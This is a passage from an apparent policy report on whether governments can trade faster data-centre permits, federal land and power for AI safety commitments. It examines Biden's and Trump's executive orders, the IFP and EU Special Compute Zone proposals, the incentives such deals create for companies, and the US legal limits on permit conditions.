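National governments also use light regulation to compete. In January 2025, President Trump issued an order on AI that removed several of President Biden's safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues interpret the order as an invitation to companies to move operations to the United States. But less than 18 months later, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a country that promises light regulation may not keep that promise.

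Nor have American states simply copied the weakest law. The 2026 Illinois law requires the independent audits that California dropped.

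## Can permits and power be traded for safety commitments?

A government that can get a data centre running sooner can ask the company for safety commitments in return. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt site one month earlier is worth slightly more to the company than it would spend over the site's life on a safety requirement costing $5 million a year. On cost alone, the company should accept the exchange.

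In January 2025, the United States offered to trade permits and power for safety commitments, and withdrew the offer six months later, before the Energy Department had invited any bids. Such a trade is a reasonable way to get commitments on security and testing, but developers will only agree to it if it saves them time, and building on American federal land may not.

### Biden's offer of federal land

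President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for data centres able to train a leading AI model. Companies would lease the land at market value, own what they built and cover all the costs. The departments would try to have every site fully permitted by the end of 2025 so that it could run at full capacity two years later.

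In return, companies had to accept ten sets of lease terms. Several, such as buying American-made chips and offering spare compute to start-ups, had little to do with AI risk. The table shows the four that mattered most for safety and security. The AI Safety Institute was the Commerce Department's body for testing advanced models.

| Clause | What the lease would require | What the order left open |
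|---|---|---|
| 4(h)(iv) | Follow security standards for the site, its equipment and model weights | Which standards would apply |
| 4(h)(v) | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models at the site | What would happen if a model did badly |
| 4(h)(vi) | Report investors, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk | Who would count as a risk |
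| 4(h)(vii) | Help with recurring assessments of the models' effects on national security | How often, and in how much detail |

The evaluation clause was broader than most AI safety laws because it covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". It would have applied to a copy of Heron that the developer had trained elsewhere. It would also have applied to a successor that the developer never sold, which would be hard to regulate under the EU's AI Act. The security clause covered weights developed at the site, arguably even after the developer copied them to another country.

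But the evaluation clause bound whoever owned or operated the data centre, who might not be the model's developer. A cloud company such as Oracle, which rents chips to OpenAI at Abilene, could sign the agreement with the institute and still have no right to hand over its customer's model. It would have to write the same duty into the customer's contract. Bidders had to describe the training work they planned for the site, so officials could have raised the problem before choosing a winner.

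The clauses also gave the institute no power to block a release. If the institute had found a model dangerous in an evaluation, officials would have needed some other law to act on the finding. The departments could impose the terms only as far as their existing legal authority allowed, because an executive order can't create new powers.

### What federal sites require now

Biden's order set a very fast timetable, with the departments due to open bidding by the end of March 2025 and announce winners by the end of June. The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April, but it still hadn't asked for bids when President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July. That order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Biden's in one sentence.

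Trump's order kept the benefits the government offered companies but dropped most of what companies had to do in return. It offers financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, along with quicker environmental reviews and access to federal land. AI data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand can qualify. The order contains nothing about evaluating models or protecting their weights.

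The next day the U.S. Department of Energy chose four of the 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. According to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, the department judges proposals on their technology, finances and plans for getting permits. It leases the land "as is, where is", and the tenant must build, run and eventually dismantle everything on it.

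Neither Perkins Coie's summary nor Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* mentions a duty to test models or secure their weights. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that applicants in Idaho may discuss providing computing to the government, but that is a commercial offer.

The final leases could still include safety terms. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department in charge of the Savannah River bidding, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre. Any agreement will depend on "safety and security evaluations", according to NNSA (2026). The announcement doesn't define these evaluations. At an old nuclear weapons site, they may well concern the land and the power plant rather than the AI models.

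Building on federal land may not get a data centre running sooner. Hogan Lovells reports that in Idaho the department won't supply water rights, a fibre connection or electricity from its own network. Energy projects on federal land also trigger an environmental review, according to IFP, though the department has said it will use its shortcuts for these reviews liberally. At Savannah River, the department took almost ten months after calling for proposals to choose Amentum, which then still had to negotiate the lease. Texas took eleven days to approve the gas turbines at Abilene. A company with land and gas in Texas would have little reason to accept extra conditions for a plot in Idaho.

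Congress may also have reduced what a later president could offer by approving a bill that cuts red tape for power and infrastructure projects, which Blum (2026) reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. If every project can get a faster permit, a company has less reason to accept safety terms in exchange for one. The environmentalists quoted in Chow (2026), *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center*, had a different main complaint, that a bipartisan permitting bill would make it easier to build gas-powered data centres.

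### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposed its own version of this trade in early 2025, after Biden's order and before Trump revoked it. IFP thought the order offered companies too little and required too little security in return. The order had no full plan for faster permits, and it required new clean power even though gas was the quickest option.

IFP, a think tank, argues that competition leads AI developers to spend less on security than the public would want. Protecting a model from a foreign government's hackers is expensive, and a developer that pays for it alone may fall behind its rivals. IFP sees fast access to power as the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies, so it proposes offering that access in exchange for stronger security.

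A Special Compute Zone would be a region where companies could build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, several times the size of the Abilene site. The government would help finance power plants and speed up permits. It would also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make manufacturers fill the zones' orders for turbines and transformers before other commercial orders. Other customers would then wait longer for transformers, and IFP doesn't weigh that delay in its proposal.

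In return, the "builders, operators, and users" of the data centres would have to meet strict security requirements. Including users closes the gap in Biden's evaluation clause, because the requirements would also cover a developer that only rented the chips. IFP lists existing standards that could apply, including the government's highest security baseline for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. It says these wouldn't stop the most capable attackers, so government experts would also stage practice attacks on the data centres and screen staff.

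The proposal does much less to address what a model can do. A developer could meet every security standard on IFP's list without testing whether its model would help someone build a weapon. Biden's order was weaker on security but would have let a government institute evaluate the models.

IFP's best precedent is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. Companies that take the money must promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the conditions. This shows that large technology companies will accept security terms in exchange for public support. But those companies received cash, which a government can reclaim much more easily than the time a company saves by getting permits and power sooner.

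### A European version

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has adapted the idea for the EU in *Special Compute Zones*. Permits for a European data centre often take more than 48 months, according to the paper. In the proposed zones, officials would have 180 days to decide, and the company could start building if they didn't respond by then. The zones would be on old industrial land, such as closed coal plants, with at least 200 megawatts of power and environmental assessments already done.

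Security requirements would have three tiers, depending on what the machines are used for. Ordinary commercial work would need standard protection. Training a large model would require tighter access controls and simulated break-ins. The most sensitive government work would require special hardware and staff vetted by intelligence agencies. As with IFP's zones, the aim is to prevent theft and sabotage, and the published summary doesn't include a requirement to test what models can do.

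Someone also needs to keep checking that a site still fits its tier after it opens. A company could get approval for a data centre with standard protection, then use it to train a large model two years later. The data centre's operator could probably detect this from billing and technical data, as Heim and colleagues argue, but would need to be required to report it.

EU lawmakers are now negotiating a law with some of the same features. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would create "acceleration zones" for data centres. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, also titled *Cloud and AI Development Act*, lists three groups of measures: quicker permits in the zones, assessments of risks to European sovereignty, and common rules for public purchasing. The summary doesn't mention granting permits in exchange for model testing or protection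 of weights.

Most of the conditions under discussion concern things other than safety. The law firm Arthur Cox says the potential to reuse waste heat will matter to a site's location in the zones. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes the main dispute as being over foreign access to the European cloud market, and some companies and groups from outside the EU call the proposal discriminatory. The AI Policy Bulletin (2026) summarises Salvatore d'Ambrosio's argument that the law should give towns commitments they can enforce and a share of the benefits. He points to the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026.

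The EU has less need than the United States to trade permits and power for safety commitments, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models sold in Europe to test and secure them. A permit condition would mainly extend coverage to models that a developer trains in Europe but keeps for its own staff. That would be useful, and it would add little work for companies that already comply with the Act for the models they sell.

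### No conditions, or no construction

Some American conservatives think governments shouldn't bargain with permits this way. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that writes model laws, has published a member's draft called *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*. It says states must not use planning or utility permits "as leverage to extract access to private data, metadata, or proprietary server architecture".

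That sentence is about access to data and machines, so it wouldn't rule out every safety condition. Other parts of the draft would do more to prevent a trade. Officials would have to approve any project that met published standards, and a missed deadline would count as approval. A company would stay under the rules in force when it filed its site plan, so a state couldn't add a safety condition later. The draft also opposes special tax breaks for data centres, which would leave a state with even less to offer.

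ALEC's procedure is very similar to the one the Centre for Future Generations wants. Both would replace case-by-case decisions with a checklist and a deadline, but they differ over what belongs on the checklist. ALEC tells legislators to reject restrictions based on "speculative or unproven risks", and many people would put the dangers of future AI models in that category.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go much further than a trade with individual companies. It would stop all construction of AI data centres until Congress passes national safeguards (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The safeguards would have to ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in the gains, and that data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment.

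This would put heavy pressure on the industry to support a safety law, because a year's delay costs so much. But even if companies accepted strict tests, the ban would last until Congress also agreed on wages, electricity and pollution. Meanwhile, existing data centres could keep running, so developers that already had the most compute could go on training models while newcomers waited.

To deter companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar protections, so a developer couldn't build the same data centre with American chips in Abu Dhabi. The UAE presumably wouldn't qualify, and many American allies might not either, since a country would need laws on labour and the environment as well as AI safety.

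The AI Data Center Moratorium Act seems unlikely to pass. The House version had nine cosponsors when it was introduced in June 2026 (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), and Congress has since voted to speed up construction.

AI Now also prefers a ban, but its toolkit explains how a town that can't get one could attach conditions to a permit. Brennan and Finn recommend binding standards for pay and hiring, with violators losing the permit and the right to occupy the building. They are less keen on agreements negotiated for a single project, because these protect nobody affected by the next one. Biden's leases had the same limitation, since a developer could have let the AI Safety Institute evaluate its models at a federal site while training a riskier one on private land.

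### Would companies take the deal?

Singapore's strict energy standards didn't deter operators, but a safety condition might, because it could interrupt the business after the site opened as well as raise its costs.

Suppose a government gets a 100-megawatt site running six months early, which is worth about $272 million to the company. In return, the company accepts the $5 million annual duty, which costs $42 million over the site's lifetime, and agrees to let officials shut the site for six months if a model fails a test. A shutdown while the chips are new would cost about $1.2 billion in revenue. If the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance of one, the expected loss is $120 million. The whole package then costs $162 million, which is less than the early start is worth, so the company should accept.

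If the government could save the company only three months, worth about $136 million, the company should refuse the deal. The government could make the terms less costly for the company by stopping only the model that failed and letting the chips run something else.

The number of months saved has to be measured against the company's best alternative, which may be in another country. If Germany cut its time to power from 42 months to 24, the American figure, a company free to build in either country would save no time by choosing Germany and would have no reason to accept extra terms there. A company that needed to be near German customers might still accept them. Countries that are already fast, such as the UAE, can offer larger time savings but have the least experience with AI safety rules.

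A voluntary trade also attracts the wrong developers. Those that already test their models carefully give up very little by signing. Developers that don't want outsiders looking at their models can decline and build elsewhere, and they are the ones it is most important for safety rules to reach. This matters less if power is so scarce that hardly any developer can turn the deal down.

### Who checks, and what happens after a breach?

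A county planning office can measure noise and water use, but it probably employs nobody who can judge whether a model is dangerous. Brennan and Finn warn that governments lose technical expertise when they hand such work to private contractors, so hiring a consultant for each permit wouldn't solve the problem for long.

A town could instead require proof from somebody qualified, such as the kind of independent audit that Illinois will require from 2028. It could also ask for an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Planners would only need to check that the document existed. But a town can't order a federal agency to test a model, so requiring an agreement would work only if the agency was willing.

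Timing is another difficulty, because officials grant a permit before construction, when the models that will run in the building may not exist yet. A condition that requires model testing has to apply to each new model the developer brings in, and somebody has to keep checking for as long as the site is open.

By the time the safety commitments come due, the company already has its permit. The government can demand repayment of a grant, but it has no way to recover the six months the company saved through faster permitting. The company would also know that officials would be reluctant to revoke the permit over a late safety report.

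To keep some leverage, a government could hold a deposit that the company loses if it breaks the terms, or release the power in stages, with perhaps 200 megawatts at the start and the rest after the developer has let evaluators test its first model. IFP suggests paying out federal energy loans in stages as a project reaches milestones, though the purpose there is to share financial risk. Biden's order included plans to penalize violations of the rules on protecting hardware, but it set no specific penalty for refusing to cooperate with an evaluation.

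### What American courts allow

In the United States, the Constitution limits what officials can demand in exchange for a permit. The main case is *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). A couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one, and the commission agreed on the condition that they let the public walk across their beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court ruled that the condition had no "essential nexus" with that harm, because a path along the beach did nothing for people on the road.

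*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that a condition must be roughly proportional to the project's impact. The city had demanded part of a store owner's land for flood control and a cycle path in exchange for letting her enlarge the store. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a man had to pay a traffic fee of $23,420 to put a manufactured home on his land. The court held that conditions set by legislation face the same kind of test as those that officials set case by case.

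These cases are about demands for property, including money. A county could probably make a data centre pay for the grid upgrades it needs, because the link to the project is obvious. The county would have more trouble demanding a payment into an AI safety fund, because the risk from a model falls on people everywhere and would be the same if the model ran in the next county.

A county that requires a company to test a model takes no land and collects no money, so the *Nollan* test may not apply. Courts are usually more lenient about ordinary restrictions on how owners use their property. Requiring the company to hand over a copy of the model's weights would be riskier, since American law can treat trade secrets as property.

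Towns have only the powers that their state gives them, and their planning powers mostly cover land use. A developer could argue that the planning board has no authority over how its software behaves. The state legislature could grant that authority, but a state willing to do so could also regulate developers directly, as California does, and cover those with no data centre in the state.

Offering developers earlier places in the queue for electricity in return for safety commitments raises a separate legal problem. Federal law bars the utilities it regulates from giving any customer an "undue" preference. If a utility moved one data centre ahead because its developer had agreed to safety tests, the companies it passed could complain that the preference was undue because the tests had nothing to do with the grid.

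A government has much more freedom to set conditions on benefits that companies have no right to, such as a lease of government land or a federal loan, than on the reasonable use of their own land, which is a right. The safest design would leave the ordinary permit open to everyone and attach the safety terms to an optional benefit. Biden's order did this, but it also required companies to secure enough new clean power for the site, and finding power was already the slowest part of many projects.
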